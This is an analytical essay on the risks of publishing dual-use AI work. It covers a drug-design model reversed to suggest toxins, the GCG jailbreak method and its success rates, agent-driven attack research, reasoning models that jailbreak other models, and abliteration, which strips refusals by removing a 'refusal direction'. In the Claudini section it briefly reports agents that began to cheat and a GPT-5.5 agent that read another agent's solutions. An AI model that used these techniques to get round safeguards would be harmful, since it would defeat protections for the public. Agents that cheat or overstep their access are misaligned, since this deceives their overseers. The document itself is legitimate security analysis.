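The reversal may have been news only to people outside the field. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the commentary an example of "trivial genius". He thought almost anyone who had done computational drug design knew that an algorithm for lowering toxicity could also raise it, and he estimated that doing so would take a few hours and about $100 of cloud computing. Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the drug-discovery community's shock surprised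 him more than the result did.

The researchers' experience suggests that the idea was less familiar than von Csefalvay believed. They had spent decades using computers to improve health, and the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", according to a passage quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Still, they found the answer within minutes of being asked the question. A chemist with bad intentions would presumably have asked the same question, so publication probably saved them very little time. Publication might have given the idea to someone who would not otherwise have thought of it, but that person would still have needed a generator, a predictor and the skill to combine them.

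Most critics focused on what comes after the design. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, the researcher Kosal says that making a known poison and handling it safely is already difficult, and that a new one is harder because nobody has studied its properties. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* argues that problems such as stability and manufacturing, which help explain why AI alone has not produced miracle drugs, would also hinder a poisoner.

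The predictions themselves may also be wrong. Urbina accepted that some of the molecules would be false positives, though he thought there was a real possibility that at least one was more potent than VX. Selecting the highest scores from tens of thousands of candidates also tends to select the predictor's worst overestimates, so the top-ranked molecules are probably less toxic than predicted.

When people asked what the exercise was worth without laboratory work, Ekins replied that the program had rediscovered VX and closely related compounds, which he regarded as both validation and a reason to stop. The rediscovery is fair evidence that the program was searching in the right place, but much weaker evidence about the new molecules, and it doesn't help an attacker, since the weapon was already known. Ekins and his co-authors answered doubts about how hard the molecules would be to make by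 saying that many companies synthesise chemicals to order, with "few if any checks" against new and extremely toxic ones. If they are right, making the molecules is less of a barrier than the critics assume. But the lack of checks is a problem with or without AI, and the most direct remedy is to screen the orders.

Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, set out the whole sequence as a chain. Someone who intends harm has to choose a method, design the weapon, manufacture it, test it and deploy it, and can fail at each step. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a better design tool may change little:

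| Attacker's choice | Has a design | Can make it | Can use it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New poison, no AI | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
| New poison, with AI | 80% | 2% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Known poison | 100% | 4% | 50% | 2% |

The tool makes success with a new poison eight times as likely, but an attacker who wants to succeed will still choose the known poison, so the tool adds nothing. That would change if the new poison were easier to make or use than the known one. With these numbers, the chance of making the new poison would have to rise from 2% to more than 5%.

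The disagreement is therefore about whether a new molecule would make the later steps easier. Von Csefalvay doubted it. He wrote that there was no real need for anything deadlier than the existing nerve agents. He conceded that a weapon that avoided internationally controlled ingredients or escaped detection would interest an attacker, but the models of 2022 did not help with that. Urbina was more worried about software that plans how to make a molecule. He warned that it could help users avoid the materials on government watch lists.

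### Later assessments

By 2026, specialists still endorsed the warning but made a narrower claim about what the exercise had shown. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that it demonstrated how easily someone can redirect a generator, but not that any particular molecule was toxic. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* finds that the need for equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill still limits the danger, but that AI is eroding these barriers. It cites evaluations of language models on biological threats, which found that the models helped mainly with troubleshooting and with know-how that beginners lack. Such help is relevant to manufacturing, a step MegaSyn did not help with. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report finds substantial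 uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of such weapons.

The most official assessment is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by a working group of 15 experts for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The group cites the exercise to illustrate how AI can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals, and warns that publicly accessible prediction tools may let people screen large numbers of molecules without leaving traces in a laboratory. It also takes seriously the possibility, which von Csefalvay had discounted, that thousands of relatives of known agents are similarly lethal yet fall outside current controls. It adds that planning software might reveal ways of making weapons from ingredients that the treaty does not list.

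The group wants the OPCW to run such searches itself and find the gaps first. It also suggests using predictors on nerve agents that the treaty has listed since 2020 and about which little is public. The predictions could give inspectors an early indication of whether their existing protective measures are adequate. Any harm these uses avert counts toward D, the term in the net harm expression for harm that defenders avert because the tools exist. The amount depends on whether governments act on what the searches find, for instance by adding chemicals to the control lists.

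Experts disagree more about restricting the tools. Urbina and his co-authors proposed that developers offer their models through an API, vet the users and cap how many molecules each user can generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature without evidence that the technology could readily lead to a weapon, and von Csefalvay expected it to hamper honest research without stopping a determined adversary. An API would at least stop casual misuse of that model, but it would do little about people who can train their own predictor on public data.

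Campbell and colleagues found that deleting the most dangerous entries from a dataset before publishing it fails as a precaution, because a model can extrapolate from the entries that remain. They had more success leaving the entries in and corrupting them, for example by replacing a sensitive molecule with a similar one. Models trained on the altered data made larger errors in the sensitive range.

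Campbell and colleagues tested the method on real molecules using a harmless property, how readily a substance dissolves in fat, so the result may not carry over to toxicity. The method could also hamper defenders such as drug companies, which need their predictors to recognise very toxic molecules, because corrupted data would make the predictors worse at this. The researchers intend the method to stop individuals and small groups, since states could collect their own data.

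## GCG, published attack code and the AI agents that build on it

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described how it had searched for poisons but withheld the program. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) withheld very little when they published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* sixteen months later. They released a method for writing jailbreaks automatically, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), along with the code to run it and a set of harmful requests to test it on. Other researchers have since built on the code, and in 2026 AI agents did too. The experiments with agents provide some of the few measurements of how useful a published attack library is.

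### What GCG added in 2023

Before GCG, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. Several groups had tried to automate the work, but some reported that their searches couldn't reliably break a chatbot. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a short piece of text to add to it. The added text should make a chosen reply likely, usually the opening of a compliant answer, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

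The search tracks its progress with a number called the loss:

loss = −log(probability of the chosen reply, given the request and the added text)

The loss is 0 if the model is certain to give the reply, and it rises as the reply becomes less likely. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. GCG narrows the choice with the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each token of the input would affect the loss. The program tries some promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Computing gradients takes white-box access, so the search itself has to run on a model whose weights the attacker has.

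The test requests became a benchmark called AdvBench. It has 500 harmful strings, which an attack must make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions, for which an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

Attackers already had a similar search method, AutoPrompt, which was published in 2020 and also used gradients to choose replacements. Zou and colleagues ran both methods on two open-weight models, tuning a single piece of added text on 25 harmful instructions and then trying it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, both methods succeeded 98% of the time, so GCG added nothing in this test. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was harder to break, GCG more than doubled the success rate, from AutoPrompt's 35% to 84%.

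The more surprising result was that the added text transferred. Texts tuned on open-weight models also worked on closed models that the researchers could reach only by sending prompts. They tried 388 harmful instructions and measured these attack success rates:

| Closed model (2023) | Request alone | Simple manual trick | Best single GCG text | At least one of several GCG texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
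| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These figures are for old models, and even then they varied widely. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why texts tuned on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5. Claude 2's resistance may have come partly from a separate filter in its chat interface. Human effort also still made a big difference. When the GCG texts failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of those requests then worked.

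### The reasons for publishing

Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. They chose not to print any complete attack text. They argued that the method was straightforward to implement, that similar methods had already appeared and that any dedicated team would have found it. Since handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, they judged the added harm to be small "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as people gave models more freedom to act.

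The comparison with AutoPrompt supports part of this case, because the step from AutoPrompt to GCG was small. But publishing the code also helped less skilled attackers, who could run GCG but couldn't have written it. Once GCG has produced a text that transfers to closed models, anyone can paste it into a chatbot. Leaving the texts out of the paper therefore protected the companies only until somebody ran the code and posted the output.

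The advance notice was similarly limited. A company could block the particular texts it had seen, but Zou and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to fix the underlying weakness, or whether it could be fixed.

By 2026 researchers had produced many attacks related to GCG. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents tried to improve on these attacks, collected 33 methods. Of these, 27 were newer than GCG, including four that don't use gradients.

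*Claudini* also compared the methods on five open-weight models under equal computing budgets, scoring them by loss, where lower is better. GCG averaged 4.43, and only six of the newer methods did better, the best reaching 3.23. When the researchers tuned GCG's settings with Optuna, a free optimizer, its average fell to 3.26. Someone with the 2023 code and a general-purpose optimizer could therefore nearly match the best of the later methods as published. The comparison left out parts of some methods specific to jailbreaking, so a method that scored poorly may still work well in its intended use.

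### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who proposed new defences tested them with the published attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that these researchers usually tried a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or ran GCG without adapting it to the defence. The defences tended to do very well in these tests, but a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack to suit it.

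Image recognition researchers had already met this problem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference and got past seven. Some had only interfered with the attacker's gradient calculations and left the weakness in place, so an attacker could still exploit it by searching another way.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeated the exercise for language models. They attacked 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an e-mail. For each defence they adapted the attack that seemed most promising, choosing among gradient search, reinforcement learning and a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts. They also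 held a competition with over 500 human participants.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero. Two defences that relied on carefully worded instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of adapted attacks. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The best of four filters that screen a model's input still failed 71% of the time.

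These attackers had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much time or money it would take. A defence that makes each attempt take more time or money can still reduce the number of attackers and attempts, even if a determined team always gets through. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which they think are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are therefore better evidence that the reported success rates were misleading than that the defences were useless.

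They published their findings and methods because, without strong public attacks, developers would deploy defences that only appeared to work. This is probably the best argument for releasing attack tools, since a company that knows its filter is weak can add other protections. But public attacks had been available for two years while these defences were getting near-zero scores. Publishing attack code helps defenders only if people keep adapting it, and a widely used set of old attacks can make a weak defence look strong.

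The study also found limits to automation. Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work directly with text. On a selected group of tasks, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

### Whether real attackers use gradients

If criminals don't use gradient methods, publishing better ones helps them little. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues wrote in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks.

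In slides from a February 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues explain how they looked for exceptions. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the rest the researchers found evasion tricks that had been known for decades. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was still "We cannot prove it (yet)."

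Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented attacks that people had described as real. It notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same for gain. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It adds that outsiders don't normally have white-box access to one.

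All this evidence comes from phishing, intrusion detection and similar fields, and much of it predates the public release of GCG, so it applies only partly to chatbots. Attackers can now download a language model and compute its gradients, whereas they could rarely download a company's phishing detector. Incident reports would also miss most successful jailbreaks, because users have no reason to report them and developers can't easily tell how a user found the text.

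A better reason to expect little use of gradients is that, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, attackers choose the working strategy that takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the first- and third-place teams used only their own expertise, and needed 320 and 608 queries. An attacker who has a language model's weights can strip its refusals instead of searching for a text that gets past them, while one without the weights must hope that a text found on another model will also work on the target.

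Attackers may also be able to do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tested a GCG-style attack, accepts that real attackers may not compute gradients, but argues that they could follow much the same procedure by making random changes, testing each one and keeping the best. Gradients show which changes matter most, so using them mainly reduces the number of failed attempts.

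Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they reviewed came with public code. They wanted more authors to release their code so that others could correct their mistakes.

### AI agents improve on the published attacks

*Claudini*, which first appeared in March 2026 and was later revised, measured what AI agents could do with the accumulated attack code. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it the 33 methods, their scores and a program for testing new ones under a fixed computing budget. In each round, the agent studied the earlier results, then wrote and tested a new search program. The loop could run without human help, but the researchers stepped in when an agent began to cheat.

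The best new methods outperformed the old ones in both of the study's attack tests. Against an open-weight model that screens requests for safety, they succeeded on up to 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method. A second, independent run reached 75%. Against a model hardened to resist prompt injection, the best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 trials, while the best older method succeeded in 82% even after tuning with Optuna. The agents had developed those methods on other models and for a different task.

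The researchers used Optuna as a baseline. It made 100 attempts to improve the settings of each of 25 published methods, 2,500 in all, and its lowest loss on the development task was 1.41. The agent beat that on its sixth attempt and reached 0.12 by its 82nd version. The agent could rewrite programs and combine parts of several, while Optuna could only adjust the settings of an existing one. Optuna also adjusts settings inside Heretic, a tool that automates the removal of refusals. In the comparison with the agent, Optuna's improvements also carried over poorly to new examples.

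The agent's advantage was smaller on some models. Averaged over five models, its best methods scored 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best method tuned with Optuna. On Llama-2-7B, its two best methods scored 4.17 and 4.49, while GCG scored 4.15 without tuning and 3.05 with it. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm, and most of the progress came from recombining published ideas and adjusting settings.

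### What a curated library was worth

Since the agents mostly recombined existing work, the researchers tested how much the agents had benefited from it. They gave Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all 33 methods with their scores in one condition and only GCG in the other.

For this experiment, the chosen reply was a random sequence of ten tokens with no harmful meaning. An agent could not do well by exploiting something particular about harmful requests or refusals, so the score reflected how good its search program was. The loss for a reply of T tokens is

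loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

where each p is the probability that the model gives the right token after the ones before it. If a reply had two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its loss would be 0.69 + 2.30 = 2.99, or about 1.5 per token. *Claudini* defines the loss as the sum, but its results look like averages per token. Many weak methods score around 12 on the model in question, which is about the cost of guessing a single token blindly from a vocabulary of 150,000. On that reading, the best results in each condition were:

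| Agent | GCG alone: loss | Implied chance per token | All 33 methods: loss | Implied chance per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 12% | 0.12 | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 0.2% | 1.06 | 35% |

Both agents did much better with the library, and GPT-5.5 with the library beat Opus 4.6 without it. So for this task, access to the library's methods mattered more than which of the two models the attacker used.

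The experiment measures the value of collecting the methods more than the value of publishing them. In both conditions the 33 methods were already public and the agents could use the internet, although nobody told them to look for earlier work. Opus 4.6 still found one of the newer methods online and used it. The library supplied methods that had already been found, made to run in the same way and scored. SATAN did something similar for security holes that CERT/CC had already announced one by one.

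An attacker could redo some of that work. Rebuilding 33 methods would take about 15 hours at the speed of the agents in *Jailbreak Foundry*. This is a rough guide, since gradient attacks are probably harder to rebuild. Still, it suggests that a ready-made library may save a capable attacker days of work, and save much more for someone who wouldn't know where to start.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The figures are each agent's best losses on one model during development, and they don't directly measure success with harmful requests. The agents with the full library also started from its strongest method, so they needed less improvement to reach a low loss. While working with GCG alone, the GPT-5.5 agent discovered that a Claude agent was running on the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

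A second experiment tested something closer to an actual attack. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, converted 47 published jailbreaks into programs that an agent could run and modify. The agents then produced improved and combined versions, using only black-box access. Ma and colleagues gave two agents 20 harmful requests and up to ten queries per request against Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Agent | No library | Published attacks | Published and improved attacks |
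|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 30% | Not tested | 50% |

With only 20 requests, the published attacks gave Kimi K3 just five extra successes. On the first query, the success rate was 10% with them and 20% without, so the agent needed feedback from the model before the attacks were useful. Even so, the result is in the same direction as *Claudini*'s, and it comes from a different kind of attack.

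*RedDarwin* also suggests that old attacks still have some use after developers block them. The agents improved 44 of the 47 attacks, raising the average success rate during development from 18.8% to 47.3%. The requests used in development came from AdvBench, which had been released more than three years earlier. On a separate set of requests, an agent with the full collection of attacks and ten queries per request succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 92% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.

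But a large library may be unnecessary. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only two attack systems, which it redesigned over several generations. The resulting systems succeeded 96% of the time against Llama-2-7B, compared with 4% for one of the two starting systems, and 100% of the time against GPT-5.1, without using its gradients. Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether more starting material would have helped. The other starting system also drew on a strong published attack, so the agent began with some of the literature's best ideas.

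### The case for releasing everything

*Claudini* released all the attacks its agents discovered, along with the evaluation code. It sees little potential for serious misuse, because the attacks are not a large jump in strength and require white-box access. It also argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway".

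The claim about strength is debatable. Going from 48% to 80% against a safety filter is a large improvement, and the paper says elsewhere that its methods significantly outperform all earlier ones. But a stronger attack adds harm only if somebody would use it, and there is little evidence that criminals use gradient attacks at all.

The need for white-box access limits attackers who face a closed model, but it limits them less when the safeguard is open-weight, as the screening model in *Claudini* was. A company might put that screening model in front of a chatbot whose weights are secret. An attacker could then download the same screening model, search for text that gets past it and send that text to the company's service. The attacker would still have to overcome the chatbot's refusals and any other protections. Some attack texts that GCG found using open models also worked on closed ones,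 which is another reason for caution, although *Claudini* did not test whether its own attack texts transfer to closed models.

The argument about secrecy is the weakest of the three. In the study's own experiment, agents did much worse without a good library, so attackers who have to assemble the material themselves are at a disadvantage to those who can download it. Another option was to publish the results and give the code to researchers who asked for it. That would have slowed some attackers, but also independent researchers without the right contacts, and someone would have had to decide which requests were genuine.

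The release gives defenders a harder test, and the failures that Nasr and colleagues found show why they need one. The authors want automated attacks of this kind to become the minimum test for any new defence. A filter is also easier to repair than a stripped model, because the company running it wants it to work. The release will probably do more good than harm if filter developers run the attacks and retrain against them, but otherwise attackers get most of the benefit.

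### Reasoning models that jailbreak other models

An attacker may not need any of this code. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) told four reasoning models to talk other models into giving harmful answers. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. Each one attacked nine target models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, in conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers used 70 harmful requests of their own because they had found many of AdvBench's items redundant, nonsensical or otherwise unsuitable.

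The overall success rate they reported, 97.14%, is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a request as a success if at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. That happened for 68 of the 70 requests. DeepSeek-V3 gave such an answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two requests. Success rates for the attackers ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-R1 to 13% for Qwen3 235B.

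The attacks needed little tooling beyond a detailed set of instructions, which the researchers had refined through extensive testing. A brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear to work, and most of the persuasion techniques the attacking models used came from the detailed instructions. The models' ability also mattered. When the researchers gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, only four of 900 answers in a smaller test received the highest harm score.

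This means an attack library adds less to what attackers can already do, especially against weakly protected models. An attacker who can already get DeepSeek-V3 to answer 90% of requests by having another model chat with it can gain at most ten percentage points from better code. The persuasive messages also read like ordinary conversation, whereas GCG-style searches often produce text that looks like gibberish. Hagendorff and colleagues note that filters can easily detect such text by measuring how improbable it is.

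A library of published attacks has more room to help against well-protected models. The persuasion attack nearly always failed against Claude 4 Sonnet, and in *RedDarwin*, agents without a library succeeded only 25% to 30% of the time against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Giving Kimi K3 published attacks doubled its success rate. The two studies used different requests and judges, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that published attack code helps attackers most against models with the strongest safeguards.

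Hagendorff and colleagues also found a simple defence. When they added a fixed safety reminder to every message the targets received, only five of 900 messages in a small test led to the highest harm score. They did not measure whether the reminder also made the models less helpful with legitimate requests, and an attacker who knew about it might find a way around it.

They published these findings but withheld the instructions, the requests and the example conversations, which they offered to share with researchers for safety work. That keeps the most useful material from casual attackers, while developers can still learn which models are vulnerable and test the defence. The protection may not last long, because the paper describes the main persuasion techniques in general terms, and agents like those in *RedDarwin* could do much of the trial and error needed to write new instructions.

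## The refusal direction, an interpretability finding used to strip models

Abliteration, the most popular way to strip refusals from a model's weights, comes from interpretability research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated what happens inside a chat model when it declines a request. In each of the 13 models they examined, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model refused. Deleting that direction from a model's weights made it answer most harmful requests and left it otherwise about as capable as before.

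### Finding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied the activations that a model keeps for each token, a long list of numbers to which each layer adds something. To find the refusal direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average on harmful instructions) − (average on harmless instructions)

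The result depends on where in the model the activations come from, so each model has many candidate directions. The researchers tested them on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

To remove the direction from a list of activations x, they scaled r to a length of 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted the part of x that points along it:

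x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The term in brackets is a single number that measures how far the activations point in the refusal direction. To calculate it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Real lists have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average is (4, 5) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). With invented activations, the subtraction affects three requests like this:

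| Request | x | r̂ · x | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a nerve agent | (5, 5) | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| How doctors treat nerve agent poisoning | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| How to bake bread | (6, −2) | 2 | (4.8, −3.6) |

For the first request, r̂ · x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the method subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), from (5, 5). Afterwards the request for a weapon and the medical question have the same vector, because they differed only along the refusal direction. The vector for the question about bread is still different. The edit also changes the vectors for the harmless requests, so it could damage the model if the direction represents much besides refusal.

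The researchers first did this subtraction while the model was running. They then showed that applying it once to the weights that write into the activations has exactly the same effect. The edited model never produces the direction, and people can copy and run it like any other model.

### Tests on 13 models

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. To test whether refusal depends on the direction, Arditi and colleagues removed it and gave the models 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set of test requests. The models refused nearly all of these before the edit and far fewer after it.

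To test whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal, the researchers added it to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that the information could be dangerous.

A model that has stopped apologising hasn't necessarily given a harmful answer, so the researchers also used judges. The clearest figures come from 159 requests in HarmBench, a safety test with its own judge. They show these attack success rates:

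| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, run separately on each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% | Not tested |

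A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. HarmBench uses each model's default system prompt, and Llama 2's contains explicit safety guidelines, which may help explain why the edited Llama models still refused so often. But people who run a model on their own computer can leave the system prompt out, so the rates without it better show what an attacker could do. The unmodified models were tested with their system prompts, so part of the increase for Llama 2 may come from dropping the prompt rather than from the edit.

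The edit did little measurable damage. The researchers tested models with the evaluation harness lm-eval and report results for the largest model in each family. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. However, all of these models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss.

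Arditi and colleagues also used the direction to study why GCG-style jailbreaks work. They added one jailbreak text to harmful requests and measured the refusal direction in the smallest Qwen model. The text made the direction about as weak as it was for harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it strong. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the added text. The experiment covers only one text and one model, but it suggests that a jailbreak and a weight edit can disable the same mechanism.

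The researchers warned that their findings might not hold for larger or newer models. But abliteration still works on at least one recent model. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that when Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, the model's scores on three refusal tests fell from about 90% to between 2% and 12%.

### Later corrections

Arditi and colleagues named r the refusal direction for its effect, and acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Later work suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao who led the survey of evaluation harnesses), which found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. The first appears while the model reads the instruction, and the second just after it. During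 a jailbreak, one can appear without the other.

Ifebi and colleagues found a similar gap when they translated harmful requests into 17 other languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, translation alone bypassed refusal about 8% of the time in the languages with the most training data, but more than 70% of the time in those with much less. In many of the languages with less data, a simple classifier could still detect from the activations that a request was harmful. The activations encoded the harm, but not strongly enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

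This distinction may be more useful to defenders than to attackers. A company that runs its own model could monitor for the harmfulness signal and block a request even when the model fails to refuse it. Monitoring doesn't prevent misuse of an open-weight model on an attacker's computer, because the attacker can leave the monitor out.

Later work has also corrected the word "single" in the paper's title. Ifebi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that refusal depends on cones of directions, which are sets formed by mixing a few basic directions in different proportions. If many directions control refusal, deleting one may leave some of the mechanism in place.

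In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied the different reasons models refuse. Their 11 categories included harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. They calculated a separate direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions were roughly 53 to 66 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6).

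Yet when Joad and colleagues added these directions, nearly all of them made the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model phrased the refusal. Removing a direction gave more varied results. When they removed the direction for harmful requests, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed most kinds of refusal.

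These corrections matter a good deal for explaining refusal, but less to an attacker. The refusals that survive the simple edit are mostly of the "I need more information" kind, which don't protect anyone. The edit also drove wrongful refusals of harmless requests towards zero, which helps explain its appeal to people who mean no harm and are tired of chatbots treating ordinary questions as dangerous.

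### From a forum post to thousands of stripped models

Stripped models are older than abliteration. According to *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they have been on Hugging Face since at least 2023, when the developer Eric Hartford released one. He had fine-tuned it on example conversations after filtering out the refusals.

Research on the refusal direction also began in 2023. Nina Panickssery, one of the paper's authors, proposed looking for it, and Arditi and Obeso posted early experiments with a single Llama 2 model on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. A later post announced the general result.

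Other people soon started using the method. Labonne (2024) published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial with code, on Hugging Face on 13 June, citing the post. He had simplified a notebook (a document that mixes explanation with runnable code) by a pseudonymous developer, who had adapted it from the researchers' notebook. That developer had already written a library for the method and uploaded a collection of models stripped with it. These models were available before the full paper came out that same month.

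By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the American radio station WYSU (2026). They outnumbered models stripped in other ways.

The finding accounts for only part of the tenfold increase. Developers also released many more open-weight models in those two years, so there were more models to strip. Some of the people who abliterated a model would otherwise have removed its refusals by fine-tuning. The count also doesn't show who downloads the models or why, and one popular model may have more users than a thousand obscure ones.

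### How abliteration compares with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could already remove refusals in 2023, so the finding helps attackers only to the extent that it improves on that method. Arditi and colleagues estimated that abliterating a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. Lermen and colleagues had spent under $200 to remove the safeguards from a model of the same size by fine-tuning.

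| | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for a 70B model | Under $200 | Under $5 |
| Data | Usually harmful requests with harmful answers | Harmful and harmless requests, without answers |
| Training | Yes | No |
| Effect on ability | Small in several studies | Small in the paper, larger in some later versions |
| Closed models | Possible if the developer offers fine-tuning | Not possible without the weights |

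A saving of $195 would hardly matter to an attacker planning serious harm, and it matters even less to the people who download the finished model. With a hypothetical 10,000 downloads, the more expensive method costs two cents per download.

Volunteers who strip one new model after another have more to gain from the cheaper method. If every abliterated model on Hugging Face had 70 billion parameters, stripping 6,000 of them would cost up to $1.2 million by fine-tuning and up to $30,000 by abliteration. Most are probably smaller, so both totals are too high, but the gap may explain why abliteration suits hobbyists. In the expression for net harm, the finding probably raised N only a little by helping attackers strip models themselves, and more by increasing the supply of models that other people had stripped.

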